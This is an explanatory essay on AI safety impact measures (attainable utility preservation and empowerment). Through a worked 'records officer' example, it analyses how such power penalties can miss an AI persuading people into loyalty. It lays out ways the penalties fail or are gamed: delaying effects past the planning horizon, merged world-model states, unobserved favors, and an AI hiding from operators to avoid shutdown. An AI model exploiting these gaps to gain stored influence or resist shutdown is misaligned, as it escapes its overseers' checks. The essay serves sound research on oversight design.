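# Representing other people's beliefs and loyalties in estimates of an AI's power

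## How an AI's power is measured, and what a world model contributes

Impact measures are AI safety methods that aim to keep an AI system from changing the world more than its task requires. The designer picks a number that grows with the side effects of an action, or with the power the action would bring the system, and subtracts it from the reward the system receives for its task. Training on the reduced reward favors ways of doing the task that keep this number small. The two main formal measures of power are attainable utility and empowerment. Both depend on a forecast of what the system could bring about from its current situation, some of it through people.

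One reason for such a penalty is that designers rarely manage to write down everything they care about. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase in its path, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could break too many other things to list. One remedy they discussed was to penalize influence itself, so that a system avoids positions from which it could easily do harm, even if it has no plan to. For example, they would prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, whatever it plans to do with the water.

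Power is an obvious target for a penalty of this kind, since money, access and knowledge help with almost any goal, including a badly specified one. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), says that nobody knows how to align a very intelligent agent with human interests, and investigates whether designers can still build smart agents that have limited impact and do not seek power on their own.

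Much of a person's power comes from other people's willingness to act for them, as when an army follows a general's orders. Similarly, an AI system without a key to a building may still get in if it has won the trust of a guard who opens the door. *Stored influence* is a lasting change in a person's attitudes that would make them act as the system wishes later. The system persuades the person at one time and benefits at another, and nothing physical need look different in between. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this field, Naiff and Goel (2023) note that a system under a limit on its own power might convince a human to do its bidding.

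### Attainable utility

Attainable utility is how well a system could achieve a given goal from its present position if it pursued that goal as well as possible. A driver at home with a full tank has high attainable utility for the goal of reaching the coast, whether or not she ever goes.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built a penalty on this idea and called it attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer supplies a set of *auxiliary goals*, which are goals other than the assigned task, each in the form of a reward function. The penalty for taking an action is then

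Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current state of the environment, a is the action under consideration, and ∅ is doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility for auxiliary goal i, meaning the total reward, with later reward counting for less, that the system could expect under that goal if it took action a now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the same total if the system did nothing at this step and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The vertical bars take the absolute value of the difference, and Σᵢ adds up these values over all the auxiliary goals.

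Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, whose attainable utilities would be 4 and 6 if the system does nothing, and 5 and 3 if it takes some action. The penalty for the action is 1 + 3 = 4. So that the units don't matter, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scale, which can be the total attainable utility after doing nothing (here 10). They then multiply by λ, which sets how cautious the system should be. If λ is 0.5, the penalty lowers the system's reward for the action by 0.2.

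AUP penalizes the gain of 1 as much as it would a loss of 1, even though greater ability seems harmless in itself. It has to count gains to act as a check on power. Turner and colleagues defend the choice with the case of shutdown. If the operators are about to switch a system off, hiding from them raises the system's attainable utility for practically every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

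The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people care about. Attainable utilities tend to rise and fall together. Damage to expensive machinery, for example, makes it harder to make many different products, so it has a fair chance of lowering the attainable utility of a randomly chosen goal. Turner and colleagues drew auxiliary goals at random in small grid worlds and found that as few as five were enough to avoid side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, later used a single random goal in larger worlds built on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules turn cells on and off. These are toy settings, and they do not test persuasion. Where humans appear in the 2019 grids, they are figures the system should avoid bumping into or obstructing, and they are not modeled as having opinions about the system.

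AUP tracks what the system could do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) groups AUP with measures that take the agent's perspective and proposes measuring what humans are able to do instead. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP formula to language-model agents by replacing the Q-values, which are hard to compute, with scores from any set of overseers.

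### Two baselines

A penalty on change needs a *baseline*, a course of events to compare an action with. The starting state doesn't work as a baseline, because the system would be penalized even for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. The two serious candidates both use inaction as the baseline, but they differ in when the inaction begins.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the difference with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will break when it reaches the end, and a robot earns a reward for lifting it off. The *inaction baseline* is a world in which the robot never acted, so the vase soon breaks. After the rescue, the intact vase is a departure from that baseline, and the robot keeps being penalized for it. The robot can stop the penalty by collecting the reward and then putting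 the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

The *stepwise baseline* is what would happen if the AI did nothing now, given everything that has already happened. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the AI is penalized for the rescue only once, when it happens. Turner and colleagues introduced this baseline, and the term Qᵢ(s, ∅) in their formula implements it. For stored influence, the choice of baseline determines how long a new loyalty counts as a departure. It counts for as long as it lasts under the inaction baseline, but only at the moment of persuasion under the stepwise baseline, which afterwards includes it.

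The stepwise baseline works less well when consequences are delayed. If a robot puts a vase *onto* the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so a direct comparison of the two states misses the damage. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes the broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both branches forward, with the robot idle in each, and compare them over later steps as well.

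AUP has a related problem with off-switches. Qᵢ is the value of pursuing the goal as well as possible from the next step on, so disabling the switch now gets nearly the same value as doing nothing now and disabling it a moment later. The one-step version of AUP failed Turner and colleagues' off-switch test for this reason. Their fix was again a projection, which requires a model of what happens next.

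### Empowerment

Empowerment is a measure of control that does not depend on a system's goals. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a system's actions can carry into later states the system can sense. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a general-purpose measure, with examples from the animal kingdom, the social sciences and games in mind.

The idea comes from the theory of communication, where the capacity of a channel is the most information that a sender can reliably get through it. In this case the action is the message, the world is the wire, and the system's own later observations are the receiving end. In symbols,

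Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

where A is the action, S′ is what the system senses afterwards, and I(A; S′) is their mutual information, meaning how much a look at S′ reduces one's uncertainty about which action the system took. The maximum runs over p(a), all the ways of mixing the available actions. The system need not behave in the way that achieves the maximum; as with attainable utility, only the potential counts.

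When every action has one certain outcome, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the system can tell apart. Suppose a robot stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. It can tell from the room which door it took, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, as much information as the answers to two yes-or-no questions. If two of the rooms look identical to its camera, it can tell only three outcomes apart, and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If each door opens onto a random room, seeing the room gives no information about which door the robot took, and its empowerment is zero.

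In many settings, an agent gains control over the outcome across several steps, so researchers treat a whole sequence of actions as one message. The original definition fixes the sequence in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) builds on a later version in which the agent can respond to what it observes along the way, which is closer to how a conversation works.

Empowerment was meant to apply to social standing from the beginning. In their introduction *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) recall that the 2005 paper listed money in a bank account, social status in a group of chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium as things a single formula could treat alike. Researchers in that tradition treat empowerment as something to maximize, a drive that keeps an animal or robot from getting stuck. Amodei and colleagues instead asked about penalizing it.

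They also saw that the penalty would not quite work as it stood, because empowerment measures how precisely a system controls the world, regardless of the stakes. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes adds only one bit, since the system can only press it or not. Someone who sits in the room writing down everything the system does brings empowerment to its maximum, though the notes may affect nothing. A naive penalty could even reward a system for smashing a vase to remove the option of smashing it later. The note-taker example matters most here because it involves a person. The score rises because the person's behavior depends reliably on the system's, which is as true of a clerk taking dictation as of a devoted follower.

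In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimate empowerment from records of text interactions. They use the actions an agent tends to take, rather than the best possible mix used in the classical definition, and call the result effective empowerment. In two text games small enough to calculate the true values directly, their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. For agents that browse websites and use software tools, they found that higher empowerment went with better average performance on tasks.

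### What the world model contributes

Nobody can observe either number directly. Estimating what a system *could* achieve requires predicting the results of actions it has not taken. The part of the system that makes these predictions is its *world model*, whether a programmer wrote it or training produced it. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) uses the term broadly and stresses that a world model need not capture every aspect of an environment. Which aspects are worth including depends on the purpose.

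A power penalty omits whatever the AI's world model leaves out. Salge and colleagues say that an agent works with an estimate of its own empowerment, based on its world model, and that a poor model can skew that estimate. Naiff and Goel make the same point about impact measures, where the system uses its own imperfect model to estimate both the baseline and the departure from it.

If two situations differ in reality but have the same description in the model, the model makes the same forecasts for both, so every Qᵢ is the same, and so is the empowerment. If an action's only effect is to move the world from the first situation to the second, the model predicts the same future for the action as for doing nothing. Every term in the AUP penalty is then zero, as long as the auxiliary goals reward states of the world and not the act itself. Adding more such goals doesn't change the result.

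One version of AUP in Turner and colleagues' experiments skipped the model and learned the Q-values directly by trial and error. This does not help, because a table of learned values has one entry for each state it distinguishes, and two situations that share an entry get the same value.

Merging different situations in a world model can reduce a system's calculated empowerment to zero. Suppose a lamp has one button for on and one for off, but on half of all days someone has swapped the wires. A system that can tell which kind of day it is controls the lamp completely and has 1 bit of empowerment. If its model treats the two kinds of day as the same, each button appears to light the lamp half the time, and its calculated empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues state the general rule that, on average, empowerment calculated with no information about the state of the world is never higher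 than with partial information, and with partial information it is never higher than with full information.

A capable system will often have more of a world model than anyone deliberately gave it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be recovered from the agent's choices. The proof assumes the agent fully observes its environment, but nobody fully observes another person's loyalties. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that are partly hidden and partly random.

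A penalty on an AI's power depends on which model its designer connects to it and what the designer chooses to count. A system could predict people very well when choosing its words and still have its power scored by a cruder model that treats people as inert objects. Even a good forecast helps only if the measure uses it. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), for example, limits an agent's power by looking ahead with a learned world model, but it defines power as the set of software tools available in a given state, so a person's trust would affect the measure only if it changed that set.

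### The records officer

A small example makes the problem possible to calculate. An archive has one records officer, who will take one of two actions, X or Y (for example, releasing a file or keeping it closed). An AI system can only ask the officer for X or Y, and afterwards it can see which one the officer chose.

The officer may be neutral or loyal. A neutral officer ignores the system's request and picks X or Y with equal probability. A loyal officer does what the system asks 90% of the time and otherwise takes the other action. Some time before the request, the system can talk with the officer, which may make a neutral officer loyal.

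If it does, the change is the simplest form of stored influence. To represent that change, a world model needs an *attitude variable*, meaning any part of the model that stands for what a person believes, wants or is loyal to. The variable doesn't have to be labelled "loyalty", since models of other people come in several kinds, but its value must differ between the neutral officer and the loyal one. The variable is needed because, until the request arrives, a complete inventory of the archive, including the keys on the officer's belt, could be the same in both cases.

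## How one person's loyalty enters the calculation

A few assumptions let us put exact numbers on the officer's loyalty. The conversation always makes a neutral officer loyal, the system has only one chance to hold it, and the system can reach X or Y only through the officer. An officer who receives no request picks X or Y with equal probability, whether loyal or not. For now, later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

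### With an attitude variable

The auxiliary goals here are "X happens" and "Y happens", each worth a reward of 1 if it comes true and 0 otherwise. With a neutral officer, the attainable utility of each goal is 0.5, since the system's request makes no difference. With a loyal officer, it is 0.9, since the system can get either outcome with that probability by asking for it. The two 0.9 figures add up to more than 1 because they belong to different plans, and the system can carry out only one.

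The conversation therefore raises the attainable utility of each goal by 0.4, and the AUP penalty over both goals is 0.8. Dividing by the scale, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, leaves the penalty unchanged. With Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67, the conversation would reduce the system's reward by 0.54, more than half of the reward of 1 that most of their experiments gave for reaching the goal.

Empowerment requires one more definition. The entropy of an event with probability p is

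H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and it measures, in bits, how uncertain the event is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain event has none. With a neutral officer, the choice of X or Y gives no information about what the system asked for, so empowerment is zero. Now let the officer be loyal and let the system ask for X half the time. Before seeing the officer's choice, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the request. Afterwards the observer can name the request with 90% confidence, which leaves H(0.1) = 0.47 bits. The difference, 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits, is the system's empowerment, because an even mix of requests is the best one when the officer treats both alike.

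The two measures respond differently to weaker or stronger loyalty:

| How often the officer does as asked | Gain in attainable utility, per goal | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1 |

An officer who complies 60% of the time gives the system 20% of the largest possible gain in attainable utility, but only 3% of the largest possible empowerment. So a penalty on empowerment would hardly discourage a system from gaining slight influence over someone.

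An officer who did the opposite of each request 90% of the time would get the same scores as the loyal one, since the system could usually get X by asking for Y. Both measures depend on how reliably the officer's choice varies with the request. The choice of an officer devoted to one cause, who picks X whatever the system asks, doesn't vary with the request at all.

### With the two officers merged

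Without the attitude variable, the world model represents the neutral officer and the loyal one as a single state. If all the model's data came from neutral officers, its predicted compliance for that state is 0.5. Both attainable utilities are then 0.5 and empowerment is zero, before and after the conversation. The penalty for the conversation is therefore zero, although the real officer will now do what the system asks nine times out of ten.

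The predicted compliance doesn't have to be 0.5 for this to happen. Researchers often merge states to reduce the computation needed for planning. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) defines the behavior of a merged state as a weighted average of its members' behavior, with any weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, the merged officer's compliance is 0.7, both attainable utilities are 0.7 and empowerment is 0.12 bits, both before and after the conversation. This model allows for the system having some influence over officers in general, but it still gives the conversation no penalty. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) lets the weights differ from action to action. That could make the merged officer more responsive to one request than to the other, but its responsiveness still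 wouldn't change when the real officer becomes loyal.

This is a case of the general rule that two situations with the same description in the model get the same scores. The rule holds for any discounting and any horizon.

For loyalty to affect the score, the model must give the two officers separate states and predict different behavior from them. If it predicts the same behavior from "loyal officer" and "neutral officer", the label has no effect. A model with no such label could instead keep a record of the conversation and predict more compliance after it, and the record would then serve the same function as an attitude variable.

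Merging states is harmless under some conditions, but the officer example doesn't meet them. According to *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014), merging can succeed only if the values of interest can be written as functions of the merged states. The attainable utility of "X happens" is 0.5 with one officer and 0.9 with the other, and no function of the single merged state can return both.

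Abel and colleagues prove a less strict version. If the Q-values of merged states differ by at most ε for every action, then planning with the merged model loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in total reward. The discount factor γ makes a reward n steps away count γⁿ as much as an immediate one. The bound is uninformative once it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most reward any plan could collect. Merging the two officers gives an ε of 0.4, which makes the bound uninformative for every γ of 0.2 or more. At the γ of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, ε would have to be below 0.002 for the bound to be informative.

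This guarantee covers one goal at a time, which matters for a power penalty. If the system's task is to index the archive, the officer's loyalty has no bearing on it, and a model built for the task can merge the two officers without performing worse. But the merger hides the whole gain of 0.4 on each auxiliary goal. *General agents contain world models* points to a limit on such merging, since it proves that better performance, or success at more complex goals, requires a more accurate model. A system that was good at multi-step goals involving the officer's cooperation would have to tell the two officers apart in some way.

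### How much influence can pass through a mind

Information theory gives a related bound. Let A be the system's action, M the state of the officer's mind afterwards, and S′ what the system later senses. If the action can affect S′ only by way of the officer's mind, then

I(A; S′) ≤ I(A; M)

so the influence cannot exceed what the action conveys to that mind. It cannot exceed I(M; S′) either. This is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem, and the reason for it is that information lost at one stage cannot reappear at a later one.

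Suppose the loyal officer takes the request over a bad telephone line and hears it correctly 80% of the time. The request then conveys 1 − H(0.8) = 0.28 bits. The officer acts on what they heard 90% of the time, so the final choice matches the original request with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Empowerment falls from 0.53 to 0.17 bits, and even perfect loyalty could not raise it above 0.28 bits on that line.

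In a calculated score, M is the *modeled* mind. If the officer's loyalty has only one possible value in the model, the conversation conveys zero bits to it and can't affect later forecasts through that variable. By the same bound, if the model sorts people into two attitudes, that variable can carry at most 1 bit from a conversation to the future, even if the real conversation changed much more.

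That 1 bit does not limit how much influence the loyalty later gives the system. A loyal officer who makes ten separate decisions, each after a new request, gives the system up to 5.3 bits of influence over the results. A penalty that measured only how much the conversation conveyed to the officer would miss most of this influence, so the forecast has to extend far enough to include the requests.

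### Favors beyond the planning horizon

Researchers usually calculate empowerment over a fixed number of steps. If the officer's decision is 30 steps away, the system's five-step empowerment just after the conversation is zero whether the officer is loyal or neutral. The computation required grows quickly with the number of steps. With five possible actions per step, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and about 9 × 10²⁰ sequences of thirty.

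Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that builds long sequences out of short ones and keeps only those that contribute most to empowerment at each stage. This might not help here, because a conversation with no visible result in the first few steps contributes nothing at that stage, so the shortcut could discard it before the calculation reaches the request.

A horizon can also be too long. Salge and colleagues consider an agent in a small maze with a horizon of 100 steps. The agent can reach every square from any other in that time, so its empowerment is the same everywhere. If the horizon covers both a conversation and a request, a system facing a neutral officer already has 0.53 bits of empowerment before the conversation, because it could win the officer over and then make the request. Loyalty adds to the score only if the system would otherwise have lost the chance to create it,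 which is why the example allows only one conversation.

This is the same problem that AUP has with the off-switch. If the system could talk to the officer just as well at the next step, the attainable utility after doing nothing now is also 0.9, so the penalty is zero. For the off-switch, with staying on as the only auxiliary goal, Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 when γ is 0.996.

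In their experiments, the projection that fixed this kept the system idle in both branches up to step 9. For the officer, the idle period has to last past the chance to talk but end before the officer decides. If it continues past the decision, the system never makes its request, the loyal officer picks at random, and the two branches look alike. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) criticizes these idle projections on similar grounds, using the example of an agent that can jump but cannot plan its landing. It suggests projecting the agent's current policy instead. In the archive, that would reveal the favor only if the policy included asking for it.

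Discounting gradually reduces the weight of later rewards. When γ is 0.996, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 1.8% of its value, so the gain of 0.4 shrinks to 0.007. If "X happens" and "Y happens" are the only auxiliary goals, the scale shrinks by the same factor and the scaled penalty stays the same. But if the set also includes goals that yield reward sooner, the scale stays large and the favor adds almost nothing to the penalty.

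*Towards a New Impact Measure*, the blog post that first proposed AUP, suggested looking ahead as far as 100 years, but still lists delaying an impact until after the horizon as a known way to game the penalty. Naiff and Goel find the same weakness in a variant that judges a whole plan over a fixed window. Loyalty suits such a delay because it can last for years without machinery to maintain it.

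The choice of baseline determines whether the system is ever penalized for *holding* a new loyalty. The stepwise baseline counts the loyalty only at the time of the conversation, when the decision is still out of range, so the system is penalized only for using it. A request for X raises the chance of X from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers the chance of Y from 0.5 to 0.1, for a penalty of 0.8. The inaction baseline counts the loyalty as soon as the decision is in range. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) recommends the inaction baseline because, under the stepwise one, projections in which the system does nothing miss some delayed effects. The inaction baseline does encourage the system to offset its effects, but here that would mean making the officer neutral again, which seems less worrying than breaking a vase it had rescued.

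### Favors the system never observes

Empowerment counts only results that the system can sense. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a grid that has a box in the middle. If the robot can push the box but cannot perceive it, its empowerment is the same as if there were no box. If it can also perceive the box, its empowerment is higher near the box, although its ability to move things has not changed. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, state as a rule that information must be both actionable and perceivable to contribute to empowerment.

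If the system never learns whether the officer released the file, its empowerment over that choice is zero, no matter how loyal the officer is or how well the system models that loyalty. If it hears through a clerk whose reports are right 80% of the time, its empowerment is 0.17 bits, the same as for the bad telephone line, because noise has the same effect at either end. But the file is just as public when the system hasn't heard about it. Depending on what the system learns is a serious defect in a safety measure, because a favor can do harm without the system knowing.

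The designer chooses what counts as sensing. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulate two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each driven by its own agent. When one agent is much stronger, it tends to hold its own pendulum upright and restrict the other's movement. Each agent senses only its own pendulum's angle, so control over the other pendulum does not count in its own right towards the agent's empowerment. Shah and colleagues say empowerment could in principle measure influence over others too, but leave this for future work. Measuring such influence in the archive would mean adding the officer's choice to the list of sensed outcomes, whether or not the system will observe it.

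The effect of sensors on AUP depends on how the designer defines the auxiliary goals. In 2019, Turner and colleagues defined them over states of the environment, so the goal "X happens" keeps its gain of 0.4 even if the system never observes X, provided the model includes X. *Towards a New Impact Measure* had earlier defined them over the system's own actions and observations. With those goals, an unobserved favor has no effect on AUP or empowerment.

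### Known officers and average officers

The system's empowerment is 0.53 bits when it is known to be dealing with a loyal officer. Researchers also calculate empowerment averaged over contexts, and the difference matters for a penalty. For example, the system might deal with a random officer from a department of 100, half of them loyal and half neutral. If it can tell which kind it has met, its empowerment is 0.53 bits with a loyal officer and zero with a neutral one, or 0.27 bits on average. If it can't tell, it faces an average compliance rate of 70%, and its empowerment is 0.12 bits.

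Both of these lower figures describe the department, not the present encounter. When the system wins over one neutral officer, its average empowerment rises by only 0.005 bits, while its empowerment with that officer rises by 0.53 bits. The conversation would therefore barely affect a penalty based on the average, even if the model represented every officer's loyalty correctly. To detect the conversation's effect, the designer has to compare empowerment in the situation that follows it with empowerment in the situation that follows doing nothing. Chen and Prokopenko similarly point out that agents that seek empowerment need a value for each situation to choose between actions.

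The context can be simple. Salge and colleagues define a minimal optimal context as the least information about the world that gives the same average empowerment as complete knowledge of it. For the records officer, this is only whether the officer is loyal. The model can leave out the officer's rank, mood and opinions of the archive unless they change how often the officer complies.

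## What the model must know about people

In the archive example, the world model started with the right figures for how often an officer does as asked, 50% for a neutral officer and 90% for a loyal one. A real system would need a model of people to produce such figures. The simplest models treat people as a fixed part of the environment, while others predict what a person will do from past dealings with them. More elaborate models attribute hidden beliefs and desires to each person, and some also include that person's beliefs about what others believe.

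*Theory of mind* is the ability to predict or explain behavior by attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states. A power penalty could count loyalty without theory of mind, since a model can predict that someone will do as the system asks without representing why. But such a model needs relevant past behavior to base its predictions on, and stored influence often involves people or requests for which there is none.

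### People as fixed background

Researchers often describe planning under uncertainty with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent cannot see the full state of the world, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities as it makes observations. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) points out that a POMDP does not represent other agents separately. Their actions appear only as noise in the rules for how the world changes, and those rules usually stay fixed.

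They illustrate this with a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The player can open a door or listen for growls, which come from the correct side 85% of the time. A second player may also open doors, and whenever a door opens, the tiger's position changes at random. A POMDP can include the second player only as, say, a 10% chance per turn that each door opens by itself. Past growls become less useful, since the tiger may have moved. The 10% figure stays the same however the second player behaves, because the model contains nothing about that player to update.

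A model of this kind would predict X and Y equally often for the records officer, whatever the system had told them. It adds almost no computation to planning, but it can't detect influence. A fixed compliance rate, like the merged officer's 70%, doesn't help because it is the same before and after the conversation.

### Predicting people from past dealings

Predictions improve if they depend on what has already happened between the system and the person. The first version of AUP, from 2018, based its predictions on the whole history. Its world model gives p(o | h, a), the probability that the system will observe o if it takes action a after the history h, which contains everything the system has done and observed. A conversation with the officer is part of h. The model might predict that a request for X succeeds 90% of the time after the conversation and 50% of the time without it. The conversation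 then raises the attainable utility of X by 0.4, the same increase as with an explicit attitude variable.

There is a general reason for this. Suppose a model does include a hidden mental state m, such as loyalty. Its prediction after a given history is an average over the possible mental states, each weighted by how likely it is given that history:

p(o | h, a) = Σₘ p(o | m, a) p(m | h)

Strictly speaking, a power penalty does not need theory of mind. The left-hand side has no term for mental states, so for any model of the officer's mind, there is a history-based model that makes the same predictions about what the system will observe. A penalty calculated from those predictions is the same under either model.

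The left-hand side is hard to learn directly. If a system has five possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories of 20 steps. The system will experience only a tiny fraction of them, so it has to condense the history into something smaller.

*Maximizing Expected Impact in an Agent Reputation Network* (Rens, Nayak and Meyer, 2018) represents agents' opinions of each other as reputations, which are numbers between −1 and 1. In the paper's example, a proposed trade might succeed with probability 0.1 if the other party puts the proposer's reputation at −0.6, and with probability 0.9 if the other party puts it at 0.6. Opinions change with how agents treat each other. Under one of the paper's update rules, with a learning rate of 0.5, a maximally helpful act raises an opinion from 0 to 0.5, and a second one raises it to 0.75. An AUP penalty that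 used this model would count favors done for the officer, because they make later requests more likely to succeed.

Planning with reputations takes roughly |A|(|A| + |G|) times as much computation as planning with an ordinary POMDP, where |A| is the number of actions and |G| the number of agents. With five actions and four agents, the factor is about 45. Rens and colleagues call their planning algorithm highly intractable and suggest approximations. Their model also uses the same reputation in every context, which they consider appropriate only in narrow domains.

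A richer summary of someone's behavior could be a computer program. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) present ROTE, a method in which a language model reads a record of someone's movements and writes many short programs that could have produced it. ROTE weights each program by how well it fits the record, then runs the most likely ones to predict the next move. They compared ROTE with AutoToM, which looks for the beliefs, goals and desires that best explain what someone did.

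In one test, people carried out simple tasks in a grid world, such as patrolling the grid or moving colored blocks. ROTE predicted their moves better than AutoToM did, and about as well as human observers overall. Human observers predicted much better on some tasks, including a goal-directed one, moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE is slower than some simpler methods at making a single prediction, but far faster over many steps, since it can keep running the same programs. Such a program could contain the rule "after the conversation, do as asked", and a penalty based on it would then count stored influence, but nobody tried to persuade anyone in these experiments.

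### Where past behavior runs out

History-based models have trouble with requests that the system has never made before. Suppose the system has asked the officer for X or Y three times, and the officer complied each time. The system now considers asking the officer to admit one visitor rather than another. A model that keeps separate counts for each kind of request has no data on visitors, so it predicts a 50% chance of compliance.

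A model with a hidden loyalty variable can do better. If it starts with even odds that the officer is loyal, the three successes raise the odds to 0.9³ : 0.5³, a probability of 85%. If loyalty applies equally to files and visitors, the predicted chance of compliance is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or 84%. The model without that variable would miss most of the system's power over who gets into the building.

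The history-based model could instead pool all requests into one count. If it started by treating every compliance rate as equally likely, it would predict an 80% chance that the officer complies with the next request after complying with the first three. But pooling only makes sense if the officer has some general tendency to do as the system asks, and a running estimate of that tendency is already an attitude variable.

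New people are also hard to model. Rens and colleagues leave open how to tell a newcomer with no reputation from a well-known agent with an average one, since both have a reputation near zero. Their update rule would change both reputations by the same amount after a single favor, although the newcomer's might well change faster. ROTE can reuse its programs when the same agent moves to a new environment, with some loss of accuracy, but for a new person it has to start again from observed behavior.

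The timing of the evidence matters most for a power penalty. Suppose the system made 20 requests while the officer was neutral, and the officer complied with 10 of them. A model that only counts successes predicts 50% compliance both before and just after the conversation, because the officer has not yet done anything different. Even after 10 more requests, 9 of them successful, it predicts only about 63%. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty for creating the loyalty depends on the forecast at the time of the conversation, so later updates to the model do not correct it.

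A history-based model would avoid this delay if it had data on other officers who went through the same conversation. The model is therefore most likely to miss the system's earliest followers. It is also likely to miss large favors, such as giving the system access to a server, if nobody has granted one before.

### Hidden beliefs and desires

A system that models a person's beliefs and desires can predict actions nobody has observed, by working out what the person would want to do. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call such a model intentional. It consists of the person's beliefs, what they can do and observe, a reward function representing their preferences, and the assumption that they choose rationally. To predict one action, the system has to solve the person's planning problem as well as its own. Jha and colleagues note that such methods also need people to specify which goals and beliefs are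 possible.

Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, applied similar reasoning to impact measures. An epistemic side effect is a change in someone's knowledge or beliefs that is not part of a system's stated objective. A true belief can do harm as well as a false one. In one of their examples, a virtual assistant correctly tells a man that the mall is open during a pandemic, and he goes and catches the disease.

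Klassen and colleagues give a robot extra reward if it leaves the world in a state where a human can do well. If the human can't see everything, the value of a state to them depends on what they have seen as well as on the state itself. For example, if a robot has moved the dishes to another cupboard, a human who watched will go straight to them, while a human who didn't will look in the wrong place first. The method therefore uses a history-state value function, V(h, s), which gives the total reward the human can expect. Here h is the history of the human's own observations and actions, which determines how they will behave, and s is the true state, which determines what effects their actions will have.

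The robot completes its task first, and then the human acts. At the end of its task, the robot receives an additional reward of

γ α₂ E[V(h, s)]

where γ is the discount factor and α₂ sets how much the human's results matter. The robot doesn't know what the human wants, so E takes an average over the value functions the human might have. In the experiments, γ was 1 and α₂ was 4.01.

Klassen and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen with two cupboards, an oven and a fridge. The robot cooks a meal, and the human comes in afterwards. The human can't see into closed cupboards and doesn't see what the robot does. Whoever takes an action loses 1 point. The robot sees everything and learns its behavior by trial and error.

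In experiments A, B and C, the robot needs utensils from the corner cupboard and dishes from the right-hand one, and it can put them back in either. The human expects to find everything in its original place. The human needs the dishes in A and the utensils in B, and tries the other cupboard if the first is wrong. Experiment C is like A, except that the human gives up after one cupboard and the robot doesn't know this.

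In experiment D, the floor is wet, and a warning sign stands in the robot's way. If the robot knocks the sign over, the human slips and loses 10 points. In E, one cupboard contains expired food. If the robot leaves the door open, the human stops to eat the food and loses 3 points for the time taken and 5 for getting sick.

Klassen and colleagues compared their robot with two others. One received no extra reward, and the other received it but assumed the human could see everything. The table shows how many points the human lost because of the robot's behavior, where −∞ means the human could not finish their task.

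| Experiment | Klassen and colleagues' method | No extra reward | Assumes the human sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: human needs dishes | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| B: human needs utensils | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C: human checks one cupboard only | 0 | −∞ | 0 |
| D: wet floor | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| E: expired food | 0 | −8 | −8 |

The robot with no extra reward put everything in the corner cupboard, because that was quickest. The robot that assumed the human could see everything used the right-hand cupboard, where such a human could reach things in fewer steps. It also knocked over the sign, since someone who can see that the floor is wet doesn't need one. The robot using the new method put each item back in its original place, which lost it 4 points, and walked around the sign, which lost it 2.

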